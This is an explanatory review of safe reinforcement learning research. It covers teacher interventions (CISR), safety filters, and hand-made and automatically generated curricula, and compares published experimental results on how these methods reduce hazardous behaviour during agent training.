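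Testing a rule takes at least one student, so the teacher needs a search method that requires few trials. Turchetta and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts how well untried rules would do and how uncertain each prediction is. The next student gets the rule with the best optimistic prediction, so the search favours rules that look good and rules about which little is known.

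### Frozen Lake: soft resets, then hard ones

The first experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with many lakes. The student moved in its chosen direction 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. It earned 6 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 on each step that did not reach it. The teacher had three interventions. Two were soft resets, which put the student back where it was one step earlier. One triggered when the student was next to a lake, and the other when it was two cells away. Both allowed an average of 0.1 rescues per episode. The third was a hard reset, which triggered next to a lake, sent the student back to the start and allowed no rescues.

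Turchetta and colleagues trained ten students under each rule and repeated the experiment, including the teacher's own training, with three random seeds. They then tested the students without a teacher:

| Rule | Success after training | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| Soft reset, then hard reset (CISR) | 96.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset next to a lake | 85.0% | 0 |
| Soft reset two cells away | 82.7% | 0 |
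| Hard reset only | 0% | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57.4% | 0 |
| No teacher | 76.8% | 3,075.6 |

Under the hard reset alone, the students never learned to reach the goal. A beginner moves almost at random on a map full of lakes, so it keeps returning to the start and doesn't discover the reward on the far side. The soft resets solve that problem, because a student that strays loses only one step and can continue from where it was. But they also make mistakes less serious than in the original task, where a student that slips into a lake has no second attempt. The students trained only with soft resets stopped improving at around 85%.

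The rule CISR found starts with a soft reset, which lets the student discover the goal, and then switches to the hard reset. After the switch, a mistake ends the student's progress much as a real failure would, but the student no longer has to find the goal by luck. The earlier curriculum method did poorly because it had to try out the interventions from scratch with every student.

### Lunar Lander: almost as many landings, far fewer crashes

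In the second experiment, the student had to land a spacecraft on the Moon. The ground was rugged and changed in every episode, except for a flat pad in the middle. The student observed the spacecraft's coordinates but not its height above the ground, so only the pad was reliably safe.

Both interventions surround the pad with an invisible funnel. If the craft crosses the edge of the funnel, or comes down over the pad at an unsafe speed or angle, the teacher stops it and places it somewhere safe. The narrow funnel keeps the student above the pad, where it learns quickly but sees little of the surrounding space. The wide funnel is closer to the original task but makes the pad harder to find. CISR settled on the narrow funnel followed by the wide one. The table gives the share of successful landings after training, then the average number of failures per student during training:

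| Rule | Standard student | Noisy sensors | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then wide (CISR) | 88.4%; 1.6 | 86.7%; 2.95 | 92.2%; 2.2 |
| Narrow only | 72.4%; 1.0 | 65.1%; 1.2 | 83.3%; 1.3 |
| Wide only | 81.4%; 3.4 | 75.1%; 4.05 | 67.4%; 4.0 |
| No teacher | 90.1%; 1,228.8 | 85.5%; 1,651.9 | 92.4%; 1,368.1 |

For the standard student, the teacher cut failures during training from 1,228.8 to 1.6 and lowered the rate of successful landings by less than two percentage points. That drop may be due to chance. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, the average success rate was 89.2% with the teacher and 88.5% without.

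A fast or badly tilted craft can still crash occasionally because the funnels don't meet the covering condition perfectly. This experiment therefore measures how well the method works when its guarantee does not strictly apply.

The other two columns show whether a teacher's rule also helps students it was not optimised for. One group had noisy position sensors, and the other had networks with one hidden layer instead of two. The benefit was about the same in both groups. The noisy-sensor test was slightly lenient, since the teacher still used exact positions to decide when to step in and these students trained for a third longer. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that a real training site could also have better instruments during training than are available afterwards.

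### Who builds the safeguards?

CISR assumes that safe interventions already exist. In a published review of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), a referee for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked how a designer could surround the danger with trigger states without knowing how the environment works. Turchetta and colleagues reply in the final paper that approximate, local knowledge is enough, and cite aircraft stall prevention as an existing safeguard. That answer is convincing for aircraft and lakes, where engineers can identify what leads to disaster one step later. In Lunar Lander, though, the designers had to know where the landing pad was and what counts as too fast or too tilted, and the student still crashed occasionally.

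If a model of the environment is available, a program can compute the safeguards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in every state of a grid world and blocks the actions above a chosen threshold. In one of its tasks, an opponent chases the agent. The software calculated the risks as if the opponent always made the move that was worst for the agent, and the agent trained with this shield learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The designer must build a correct model, and a complete table of risks is practical only when there are few enough states to list. *Leave no Trace* needs neither the model nor the table, but its reset policy has to learn from failures.

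### How much the teacher's own training costs

The failure counts in the tables leave out the students on which the teacher practised. The teacher practised on 30 students in Frozen Lake and 140 in Lunar Lander, where results varied so much that each of 14 trial rules had to be tested on ten students. Each Lunar Lander student trained for 1.5 million steps, so the teacher's practice took 210 million steps before the first student in the table began training.

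The practice students had teachers too, so they rarely failed during training. If they failed as often as the standard students in the table, 1.0 to 3.4 times each, all 140 would have had between 140 and 480 failures in total, fewer than a single student without a teacher. But the teacher also has to score each finished student, and in these experiments it did so in the original task with no rescues. The final tests ran for 200,000 steps per student, or roughly a thousand landings, and even under the best rule 10.5% of them failed, about 100 per student. If scoring a practice student took only a tenth as long, scoring all 140 would still add about 1,400 failures. CISR allows a special safe intervention during scoring, and anyone who applied the method to real machines would need it.

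One teacher can serve many later students, which reduces the problem, and Turchetta and colleagues propose training the teacher in simulation. Another NeurIPS referee doubted that such an elaborate search was necessary. With one or two switches and a handful of interventions, a simple rule such as switching at regular intervals might do as well, and the experiments don't include that comparison. A designer might also have guessed the best rule in both tasks, which was to start with the intervention that makes exploration easy and move to the one that most resembles the original task.

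In *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) write the sequence of safeguards by hand. Each safeguard tracks what the agent has done and determines what currently counts as unsafe. In a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, lava is forbidden at first, but a later safeguard permits it once the agent has collected wood and visited a workbench, where it could make a bridge. Agents that carried over what they had learned about safety from one task to the next had close to the minimum number of violations. Because the safeguards penalise the agent rather than move it, they cannot prevent a first fall into the lava.

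### Hazards that don't end the episode

CISR defines safety more narrowly than most work in this field. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes CISR's safety problem as less general than the standard formulation, and a NeurIPS referee asked what happens if some states are unsafe but don't end the episode.

Loose gravel is a hazard of that kind. The proof of eventual safety counts each unrescued entry into danger as one failure, which is correct only if the episode ends there. Suppose the robot would need a rescue in one episode out of ten, and without the teacher would get stuck on the gravel for 30 steps at a cost of 1 each. Its expected cost without the teacher is then 3 per episode, even though the limit on rescues was 0.1. The second proposition still holds, since a teacher that keeps the robot off the gravel also keeps the cost at zero, but this is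 stricter than the task requires. With a cost budget of 5, the best policy may sometimes cross the edge of a gravel patch, and a student that never touches gravel in training cannot learn when that is worthwhile.

### When the rescues stop

The plateau in Frozen Lake is an example of a general difficulty with correcting an agent's actions during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the corrections make exploration safer, but that the policy may come to rely on them. Researchers have since tried gradually withdrawing the corrections, teaching the agent to need fewer of them, and keeping them in place permanently.

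Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, gradually reduce the teacher's interventions. Their student learns to change lanes among simulated cars, and the teacher is a policy that learned to drive in a simpler setting. The cost rises as the gap to another vehicle falls below 1.2 seconds. When the cost passes a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises as the student needs the teacher less often, so the teacher then takes over only in more dangerous situations.

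Huang and colleagues compared this with a version that kept the teacher's involvement fixed. In medium traffic, students from the adaptive version crashed in 1% of test episodes and those from the fixed version in 6%. A standard PPO-Lagrangian agent, which had no teacher, crashed in 5%, slightly less often than the students with fixed help, although those students kept safer distances on average. The final student also earned far more reward than its teacher (47.34 against 30.37), so it did more than copy the teacher. Unlike CISR, the method steps in only after a cost has occurred, and Huang and colleagues claim no guarantee that the student stays within its limit. When they replaced the simulated traffic with recorded motorway traffic, the student's crash rate rose to 9%, against 15% for PPO-Lagrangian.

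In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) give the agent a reason to avoid corrections. A designer writes a function that is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the edge of danger. During training, a filter replaces any action that would make this function fall too fast with the nearest acceptable one, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches an obstacle. The agent also loses reward when the action it proposed was unsafe. After training in simulation, a humanoid robot climbed real stairs and avoided obstacles with the filter switched off. *HULK* (2026) uses the same technique for humanoid robots that push and pull heavy objects, and notes that the filter's theoretical guarantee does not carry over to the policy once the filter is removed.

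CISR assumes that the safeguards must eventually be removed, because a safeguard practical enough to keep would already be part of the agent. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead study a filter that stays on permanently. They define a perfect filter as one that overrides an action only if the action would take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. They prove that with such a filter, the agent never fails during training, and the best policy it can learn achieves as much reward as the best safe policy without a filter. In their Safety-Gymnasium experiments, filtered agents committed no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered agents.

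The theorem explains why soft resets held students back in Frozen Lake. The students learned with resets that gave them second chances, then had to act without them, whereas an agent that keeps its filter faces the same conditions during and after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this idea to robots in a competitive game. Because the same filter is used in training and in play, the robots learn tactics that seldom trigger it. But the filter relies on a learned critic, so it only approximates the perfect filter in the theorem. If the critic rates a dangerous action as safe, the filter allows it, both during and after training.

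## Does training on easier tasks first reduce unsafe behaviour?

A designer can make an agent's first tasks less dangerous instead of guarding it with a second controller. This requires neither a reset policy nor a trained teacher. The agent must still face the hazards eventually, so the method is only worthwhile if the agent then does less harm, or learns more, than one that faced them from the start. In the published experiments, agents that started with easier tasks often did less harm during training, but the effect on the final policy varied a lot between tasks and algorithms.

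### What the designer has to decide

The designer first chooses what to vary. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a legged robot that starts on level ground at modest speeds and later meets rough terrain, pushes and larger changes in speed. On the floor with gravel, the designer could vary the number of patches, their positions or the distance to the goal. A program can also generate the tasks, although Koprulu and colleagues point out that existing programs of this kind do not account for safety constraints.

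The designer then decides when the agent moves to the next stage. A fixed schedule sets each stage's length in advance, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) warns that a preset stage may be too short for the agent to learn the lesson, or so long that it over-trains. The agent in that work instead moves on when a performance measure passes a set level. Mean final reward worked better as the measure than the number of steps taken or two statistics of the learning algorithm.

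However, a demanding threshold can leave the agent stuck. In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025), a drone learned to fly through increasingly curved tubes. The researchers chose moderate thresholds because requiring a success rate above 90% would have made the drone more likely to stall at an intermediate curvature.

Finally, the designer decides what the agent carries from one task to the next. Usually the agent keeps all its network weights and continues training them, so later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* therefore recommends continuing to include some earlier cases in training. It also recommends checking that the last stage covers the conditions of real use, since an agent can do well on the curriculum and still fail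 at the target task.

### Seven tasks on one floor

Toonen and Simão built a sequence of seven tasks by hand, with tasks 0 to 5 leading up to the target task. The robot's sensors and actions stay the same, so it can keep the same network from task to task. Each task adds one difficulty, such as a hazard on the straight line to the goal, and brings in more of the target task's layout. The cost budget is always 5.

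Their fixed schedule gives harder tasks more time. It also ends each practice task before the average agent has finished improving, partly to save time and partly because an agent that trains too long on an easy task may pick up habits that are unsafe later. An epoch is 1,000 steps:

| Task | First epoch | Epochs on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 |
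| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |
| Target | 700 | All that remain (2,300 in the longest runs) |

Their adaptive version replaces the switching times with a test of the individual agent. The designer picks a required number of successful epochs, N, and a factor β that makes the cost test stricter or more lenient. Training then runs as follows:

1. Start on task 0 with a success count of zero.
2. Train the agent on its current task for one epoch.
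3. If the agent completed the task and its expected cost was at most β times the budget, add one to the count.
4. If the count has reached N, move to the next task and set the count back to zero.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of epochs is over.

With β = 2, an expected cost of 10 still counts as a success, so agents reach the target task sooner. With β = 0.5, the limit is 2.5, and agents must be very safe on the practice tasks before they advance. Toonen and Simão test the expected cost rather than the cost of individual episodes so that an agent doesn't advance because of lucky starting positions.

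The successes need not be consecutive, so an agent that passes every second epoch advances after about 2N epochs. The rule never moves an agent back to an easier task and has no time limit, so an agent that keeps failing the test stays on its current task until training ends.

### Less regret for slightly less reward

The first experiment used the fixed schedule and treated task 4 as the target, because it is easy enough for most agents to learn. Toonen and Simão trained six safe algorithms for 1,000 epochs, with and without the curriculum:

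- PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, both described earlier.
- CUP and PCPO, which improve the reward and then pull the policy back towards the cost limit.
- CRPO, which raises the reward when the cost is within the limit and lowers the cost when it is not.
- PPO Early Terminated, which ends an episode when the agent would exceed the limit.

Most of the six algorithms had lower constraint violation regret with the curriculum and earned about as much reward. Without it, only CUP and PPO Early Terminated had less regret than plain PPO, which ignores cost, even though the other four were designed to respect a cost limit. With the curriculum, most of the six did.

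Final costs were similar with and without the curriculum, except in two cases where the curriculum agents had higher costs. Both versions were far over budget in those cases, so neither had learned a safe policy. Toonen and Simão tuned PPO-Lagrangian's settings for direct training and reused them for the curriculum, which if anything favours direct training.

The second experiment added the adaptive rule and kept the four most promising algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP and PPO Early Terminated. On each of the three hardest tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest regret with the adaptive curriculum, mainly because the early burst of cost was smaller. The fixed schedule reduced the burst by less. Both curricula lowered the reward slightly, but the difference was smaller in the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot reached the goal within its cost limit.

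These results support the claim that starting with easier tasks reduces harm during training, at least for PPO-Lagrangian. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because some agents spent more time than others among the target task's hazards.

### Regret avoided by never reaching the target

Most PPO-Lagrangian and PPO Early Terminated agents on the adaptive curriculum eventually reached the target task, but many CUP and FOCOPS agents did not. Staying on easy tasks is enough to keep regret low.

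A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each epoch contains one episode, that no agent exceeds the budget on the practice tasks, and that every agent exceeds it by 4 in each episode on the target task and never improves. Over 3,000 epochs:

| Training | Epochs on the target task | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Fixed curriculum | 2,300 | 9,200 |
| Adaptive curriculum, target never reached | 0 | 0 |

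In this example, the fixed curriculum cuts regret by 23% and the adaptive one removes it entirely, although none of the agents is any safer on the target task. A robot does break fewer things on an easier floor, but if its owner needs it to do the target task, the harm is only postponed.

This objection applies less to PPO-Lagrangian's results, because most of its agents reached the target. But its success rate on the hardest task peaked at only about 20%, with or without a curriculum, so lower regret on that task shows that the agents did less damage while mostly failing to learn it. Tasks 4 and 5, where success rates were much higher, provide better evidence that a curriculum can reduce harm without preventing learning.

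A clearer comparison would report the share of agents that reached the target task and measure their regret over the same number of episodes after reaching it. This would show whether practice on easier tasks makes an agent safer among the real hazards or only delays its exposure to them.

To keep agents from getting stuck, Toonen and Simão suggest running the adaptive version first and turning its typical switching times into a fixed schedule, since many of their agents changed tasks at about the same time. Every agent would then reach the target task, including some that had not yet passed the safety test on the previous task.

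### Handing over a drone one control at a time

In an earlier study from Delft, *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*, De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen (2022) trained an agent to fly a simulated four-rotor drone in stages. At first the agent controlled only yaw (the direction the drone faces), and a conventional controller did the rest. The agent then took over roll (tilting sideways), pitch (tilting forwards or backwards) and finally altitude. At each handover it kept what it had learned about the earlier controls and started with default values for the new one.

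A roll or pitch angle beyond 30 degrees counted as a crash. An agent that controlled everything from the start did not learn to fly stably within 170 seconds of simulated time, and its roll and pitch were constantly outside the limits. With the curriculum, the agent learned to control all four movements, but it crossed the roll limit while learning roll and the pitch limit while learning pitch. Yaw had no limit, so practising it was harmless but could not teach the agent to stay within one.

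The drone stayed within both limits only after De Buysscher and colleagues added a safety filter to the roll and pitch stages. The filter estimates a model of the drone during flight and uses it to search for a safe way back to a state the drone has already visited. If an action would leave no such way back, the filter replaces it. The researchers conclude that a curriculum can improve safety but cannot guarantee it.

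However, the filter can't work until it has enough data to estimate a model. In a simpler test with three masses on springs, this took 5.8 seconds, during which nothing protected the system. The filter also slowed learning, because it removed some of the random variation in the agent's actions that the learning algorithm needs. It was also slow to compute, so 40 seconds of simulated flight took more than three hours on a laptop.

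The simulation was also simplified so that each control affected only its own movement, which suits a curriculum with one control per stage. On a real drone the movements affect each other, so an agent might have to relearn an earlier control after taking over a new one.

### The same tasks with different memories

Another earlier study, *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2021), compared final policies after equal amounts of training. It simulated a wheeled robot that had to find its way through a room without a map, using laser measurements of the distance to nearby objects. One agent trained only in a difficult room with narrow corridors, for 6 million steps. The curriculum agents also trained for 6 million steps: 1 million in a room with two obstacles, 2 million in a room with a U-shaped wall and 3 million in the difficult room.

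The two curriculum versions differed only in which of the network's weights the agent could still change. In the first, all of them remained adjustable. In the second, the researchers froze the first of the network's three hidden layers after the first room and the second layer after the second room.

Marzari and colleagues then tested the agents in the difficult room and in five new ones. They also used a verification program to check whether each network followed five simple rules, such as not turning left when an obstacle is close on the left.

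| Training | Collision rate compared with direct training | Average rate of rule violations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 10.44% |
| Curriculum, all weights adjustable | 0.8 points higher | 9.42% |
| Curriculum, layers frozen | 10.1 points lower | 6.86% |

Freezing the layers almost halved the collision rate, while the ordinary curriculum made practically no difference. The researchers think that without freezing, training in each new room overwrote some of what the agent had learned in the previous one. The agents' paths through the test rooms fit this explanation. The agent with frozen layers took longer routes and collided less than the other curriculum agent, which drove more directly.

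Task order alone was therefore not enough to make the final policy safer. The study used only three random seeds per method, and the obstacles never move. Harm during training is also hard to judge, because the published training curves show success rates, and a failed episode may have ended without a collision. Freezing layers also carries a risk, since the agent cannot correct a bad habit stored in them.

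### More reward for the same cost in HASARD

Tomilin and colleagues used the three difficulty levels of HASARD, the suite based on the video game Doom, as a curriculum. They trained PPOPID, the trend-sensitive variant of PPO-Lagrangian, for 100 million steps on each level and compared it with an agent trained only on Level 3 for 300 million steps. Both test tasks have a cost budget of 5. The last column comes from the main HASARD experiments, in which the same algorithm trained directly on Level 3 for 500 million steps.

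| Level 3 task | Direct, 300 million steps | Curriculum, 300 million steps | Direct, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Reward 6.65, cost 3.89 | Reward 18.82, cost 4.90 | Reward 13.51, cost 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage | Reward 11.46, cost 5.29 | Reward 15.32, cost 5.22 | Reward 14.51, cost 4.97 |

The curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by about a third in Collateral Damage. In Remedy Rush, it also earned more than direct training that ran 200 million steps longer. In Collateral Damage, the longer direct run earned almost as much, so the curriculum mainly saved training time there.

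Neither result shows a reduction in unsafe behaviour. Cost hardly changed in Collateral Damage and rose in Remedy Rush because the directly trained agent had left more than a fifth of its cost budget unused. The curriculum agents earned more reward for a similar amount of permitted harm. The comparison covers only final reward and cost, so it doesn't show whether the curriculum reduced violations during training.

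Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because PPOPID did much worse on their higher levels than on their lower ones, which suggested it had a lot of room to improve. In Detonator's Dilemma, by contrast, PPOPID's reward fell only from 20.84 at Level 2 to 20.49 at Level 3. The two published results are therefore closer to a best case than to an average for the suite.

### Mixed results in CRAX

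In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tested the method more broadly, on four tasks with several algorithms. They again split the training steps equally between the three levels, carried the network over from each level to the next, and compared the result with direct training on Level 3.

| Task | What gets harder | Effect of the curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Number and variety of hazards | No improvement |
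| Reacher Reach | Hazards in the robot arm's workspace: 4, 7, then 10 | Better for every algorithm except PPOPID |
| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazard zones: 6, 4, then 2 metres | Better |
| Humanoid Height | Height limit: 1.30, 1.15, then 1.00 metres | Better |

PPOPID gained a lot from a curriculum in HASARD, but it was the only algorithm that did not benefit from one in Reacher Reach. A designer therefore can't assume that an algorithm that benefits from a curriculum in one task will benefit from one in another.

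The lack of improvement in Point Goal is fairly certain, because repeated training runs give similar results. Results in Walker Pathway vary much more, so the size of the gain there is less certain. At Level 1, the margin of error after ten training runs was still around 30% of the mean in Walker Pathway, compared with about 5% in Point Goal.

Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height are also the two tasks in which even an agent that ignores cost finishes Level 1 within the cost limit. An agent on the curriculum can therefore learn to walk, or to move forward in a crouch, before the limit restricts it, whereas an agent that starts on Level 3 has to learn to move and to stay within the limit at the same time.

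CRAX's transfer experiment, in which the agent first trained on Level 3 with no cost limit, helped only in Walker Pathway. In Reacher Reach, every algorithm except FOCOPS ended up exceeding the cost limit, apparently because the agents struggled to unlearn unsafe ways of reaching the target. The curriculum, by contrast, applies the cost limit at every level, so an agent that starts to rely on unsafe movements is penalised while it is still learning.

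### When the agent would otherwise be stuck

The clearest gains come in tasks where training directly on the full task gives the agent nothing useful to learn from. In *Mapless Navigation* (2021), a simulated drone had to reach a goal 4 metres away, which took at least 40 correct actions in a row. An untrained drone never reached it within the 200 steps allowed, and learned to end its episodes by flying into a wall. The researchers then placed the goal 2 metres away for the first 500 episodes before moving it to 3 and 4 metres, and the drone learned steadily. The drone had been crashing because the goal was out of reach, and starting with a closer goal removed that cause.

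In Remedy Rush, the agent has the opposite reaction and becomes too cautious. Level 1 starts with 30 small health items and 40 harmful ones, and Level 3 starts with 10 and 80. An untrained agent wandering around Level 3 will mostly pick up harmful items, and the easiest way to reduce its cost is to move less. But then it finds fewer health items and has little chance to learn their value. An agent trained on the lower levels already knows how to find them. Tomilin and colleagues likewise credit the curriculum with making exploration easier and preventing excessive caution.

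In Point Goal, neither problem is as likely. The agent earns reward whenever it gets closer to the goal, so it doesn't need to complete the task by luck before it can learn. Level 1 also has no solid obstacles, so the agent spends a third of its training without learning to avoid them. Tomilin and colleagues don't explain the lack of improvement, but an agent that can already learn on Level 3 may lose practice time on that level by training on easier ones first.

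A designer working in a simulator can check for these signs before building a curriculum by briefly training the agent directly on the target task and seeing whether it stands still, leaves much of its cost budget unused or never reaches the goal. If it does none of these, training on easier tasks first may still reduce the early burst of cost, as it did for PPO-Lagrangian, but there is less reason to expect a better final policy.

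## How can tasks be generated automatically without leading the agent into hazards?

A designer who builds a curriculum by hand has to start again for every new floor. A program can instead generate tasks during training and adjust them to what the agent can already do. Most such programs measure progress by reward alone, so they may set goals that the agent can reach only by crossing a hazard. Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), which Koprulu and colleagues published in 2025, chooses tasks based on cost as well as reward.

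### A family of tasks

The program chooses from a family of tasks, each specified by a list of numbers called a *context*, written x. In safety-maze, the simplest of the SCG test environments, the context has three numbers. Two give the goal's position, and the third is the tolerance, which is how close the agent must come to the goal to succeed. The maze is 18 units wide, so a tolerance of 5 makes a task easy and a tolerance of 0.25 makes it hard.

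A *contextual CMDP* is a family of constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), one for each context. All of them share the same states, actions and cost budget, but the reward, the cost, the starting position and the effects of actions may depend on x. The agent observes the context, so a single policy can act differently for different goals. Let R(π, x) and C(π, x) be the expected total reward and cost of policy π on task x, and let μ be the target distribution, which gives the probability of each task the agent must finally perform. The problem is then:

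maximise the average of R(π, x) over tasks drawn from μ, subject to the average of C(π, x) ≤ d

Because the constraint applies to the average cost over tasks, it can be met even when one task is dangerous. If ten goals are equally likely, and nine have a cost of zero while the tenth has a cost of 50, the average is only 5. A budget of zero rules this out, since costs are never negative.

A curriculum is now a sequence of distributions over tasks, p₀, p₁, p₂, … In each round, the program draws tasks from the current distribution, the agent trains on them, and the program uses the results to compute the next distribution. A hand-made sequence of tasks is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on a single task.

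### Moving towards the target by the shortest route

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes curriculum design as choosing the next task, given where the target lies and what the policy can already solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning via Constrained Optimal Transport*, Klink, Yang and colleagues (2022) proposed CURROT, which moves the task distribution towards the target as directly as it can while leaving out tasks that are still too hard.

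CURROT measures how far its current task distribution is from the target distribution with the Wasserstein distance, W₂, which reflects the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. For two equal-sized sets of tasks, the program pairs each task in one set with a task in the other so that the average squared distance between pairs is as small as possible. W₂ is the square root of that average. If the current goals lie 1 and 2 metres from the start and the target goals lie 5 and 6 metres away, the best pairing moves each goal 4 metres, so W₂ is 4.

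An earlier family of methods used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how probable each task is under the two distributions but not how similar the tasks are. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a curriculum can jump straight from easy tasks to hard ones. These methods also required only that the agent's average reward be high enough. An agent that always reaches goals 1 metre away and never reaches goals 9 metres away succeeds half the time on an equal mixture of the two, although it learns little from either.

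CURROT therefore applies its reward condition to each task separately. It chooses the distribution p that minimises W₂(p, μ), subject to two conditions:

- R(π, x) ≥ r_min for every task x that p can draw
- W₂(p, q) ≤ ε, where q is the previous distribution

The second condition keeps each step small because the program can only estimate R(π, x), and its estimates are least reliable far from the tasks the agent has tried. It bases them on recent results from similar tasks, which it stores in a success buffer and a failure buffer. The program represents p by a few hundred sample tasks and moves each one towards its paired task in the target set as far as the conditions allow. The tasks tend to gather at the limit of the agent's ability.

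The designer still has to define the distance between two tasks. Klink and colleagues compared two definitions on a grid where the agent had to walk around a long wall. With distance measured along the shortest walkable path between goals, CURROT's agents reached an average final return of 0.62. With straight-line distance, which treats goals on opposite sides of the wall as neighbours, the return was zero. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) instead proposes learning the distance from the agent's experience, although the learned distance is not meaningful early in training.

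### Why the goals end up in the hazards

In safety-maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach goals in a corridor along the top. It can get there safely along the bottom and up the right-hand side. The way up on the left is shorter but leads through a hazard, where the agent incurs cost. The agent loses reward until it reaches the goal, so it earns more reward on shorter routes.

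CURROT begins with goals near the start and moves them up the left side towards the top corridor, and into the hazard. These goals are still close to the agent, so it can earn a high reward by driving straight to them. They therefore meet the reward condition, and CURROT has no other test that could exclude them.

The agent trains with PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises cost. It can either drive into the hazard and collect the reward, which violates the budget, or stay outside and fail the task. Practising on these goals also teaches it nothing about the safe route on the right. Koprulu and colleagues call this a misalignment of objectives, since the curriculum selects for high reward while the learning algorithm maximises reward within the budget. They argue that any curriculum method that ignores cost can have this problem.

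### Adding a condition on cost

SCG keeps CURROT's aim of minimising W₂(p, μ) and has three conditions:

- R(π, x) ≥ r_min for every task x that p can draw
- C(π, x) ≤ c_max for every task x that p can draw
- W₂(p, p₊) ≤ ε, where p₊ is a distribution built from the success buffer

PPO-Lagrangian uses the budget d to limit the average cost over tasks, while the curriculum uses the cost ceiling c_max to determine whether a single task is safe enough to practise. In the experiments, d was 0 and c_max was 0.25 or 1, so SCG could still select tasks on which the agent was expected to exceed the budget slightly.

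A made-up example shows the effect of the cost condition. Suppose the program needs a practice goal to stand in for a target goal at position (−4, 8). Reward is measured as a success rate, r_min is 0.6 and c_max is 0.25. All the goals have the same tolerance, and the example leaves out the limit on step size.

| Practice goal | Success rate | Cost | Distance to target goal | CURROT | SCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
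| Bottom corridor (−4, −8) | 0.95 | 0 | 16.0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hazard on the left (−8, 0) | 0.80 | 2.00 | 8.9 | **Chosen** | Too costly |
| Right-hand corridor (8, 0) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 14.4 | Allowed | **Chosen** |
| Target goal (−4, 8) | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0 | Too hard | Too hard and too costly |

Both methods choose the allowed goal closest to the target. For CURROT this goal is in the hazard, and for SCG it is in the right-hand corridor. As the agent practises in the corridor, it gets better at goals further along the safe route, and eventually the target goal meets both conditions.

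### Low cost, then high reward, then the target

An untrained agent may fail both conditions on almost every task, which would leave the program with little to choose from. SCG therefore starts with relative tests, which compare each new result with the median result in the success buffer.

1. **Low cost.** A task enters the success buffer if the agent's cost on it was no higher than the buffer's median cost. Other tasks go into the failure buffer. New entries replace the oldest, so the median tends to fall. The phase ends when the median cost is at most c_max.
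2. **High reward.** A task now enters the success buffer if the agent's reward was at least the buffer's median reward. The phase ends when the median reward reaches r_min.
3. **Approach to the target.** A task must now meet both fixed limits, r_min and c_max. Once the success buffer is full, the program keeps the set of successful tasks that lies closest to the target distribution.

The paper's pseudocode differs from its main text in that the third phase continues to compare results with the buffer's medians. This test is at least as strict as the main text's if both medians stay within the fixed limits. The program never returns to an earlier phase in either version.

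During the first two phases, the program also explores around the tasks in the success buffer. It builds p₊ from bell-shaped clusters, one centred on each task, and gives task i the weight

wᵢ = α × (share for low cost) + (1 − α) × (share for high reward)

The share for low cost is proportional to how far the task's cost lies below the median, and is zero for tasks above it. The share for high reward is proportional to how far the task's reward lies above the median, and is zero for tasks below it. If the buffer holds five tasks with costs of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the median cost is 1. When α is 1, only cost counts, so the first task gets two thirds of the weight, the second gets one third, and the others get none. A new task with a cost of 0.75 would enter the buffer, but one with a cost of 2 would not.

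Koprulu and colleagues make the switch from cost to reward less abrupt by changing α gradually, which they call annealing. In safety-push, a box-pushing task, the weight on low cost fell from 1 to 0.75 over ten rounds of the first phase, and the weight on high reward rose from 0.75 to 1 in the second phase. They did not use annealing in the two simpler environments, so only cost counted in the first phase and only reward in the second.

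*Prioritizing safety via curriculum learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the paper, describes the resulting curriculum in safety-maze. The first goals had a large tolerance and lay in or near the bottom corridor. By round 50, the program had moved goals into the right-hand corridor and was reducing their tolerance. It later moved them along the top. Some goals still lay inside hazards or walls, but their tolerance was large enough for the agent to succeed from outside.

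### What the experiments compared

The main experiments used three environments with fixed hazards and a cost budget of zero. The context changed only the goal's position and tolerance, so the agent faced the same layout of hazards in every task.

| Environment | Task | Training runs per method | Steps per run | c_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-maze | Move to a goal in a simple maze | 10 | 2 million | 0.25 |
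| Safety-goal | Drive a car to a goal | 5 | 1.5 million | 1 |
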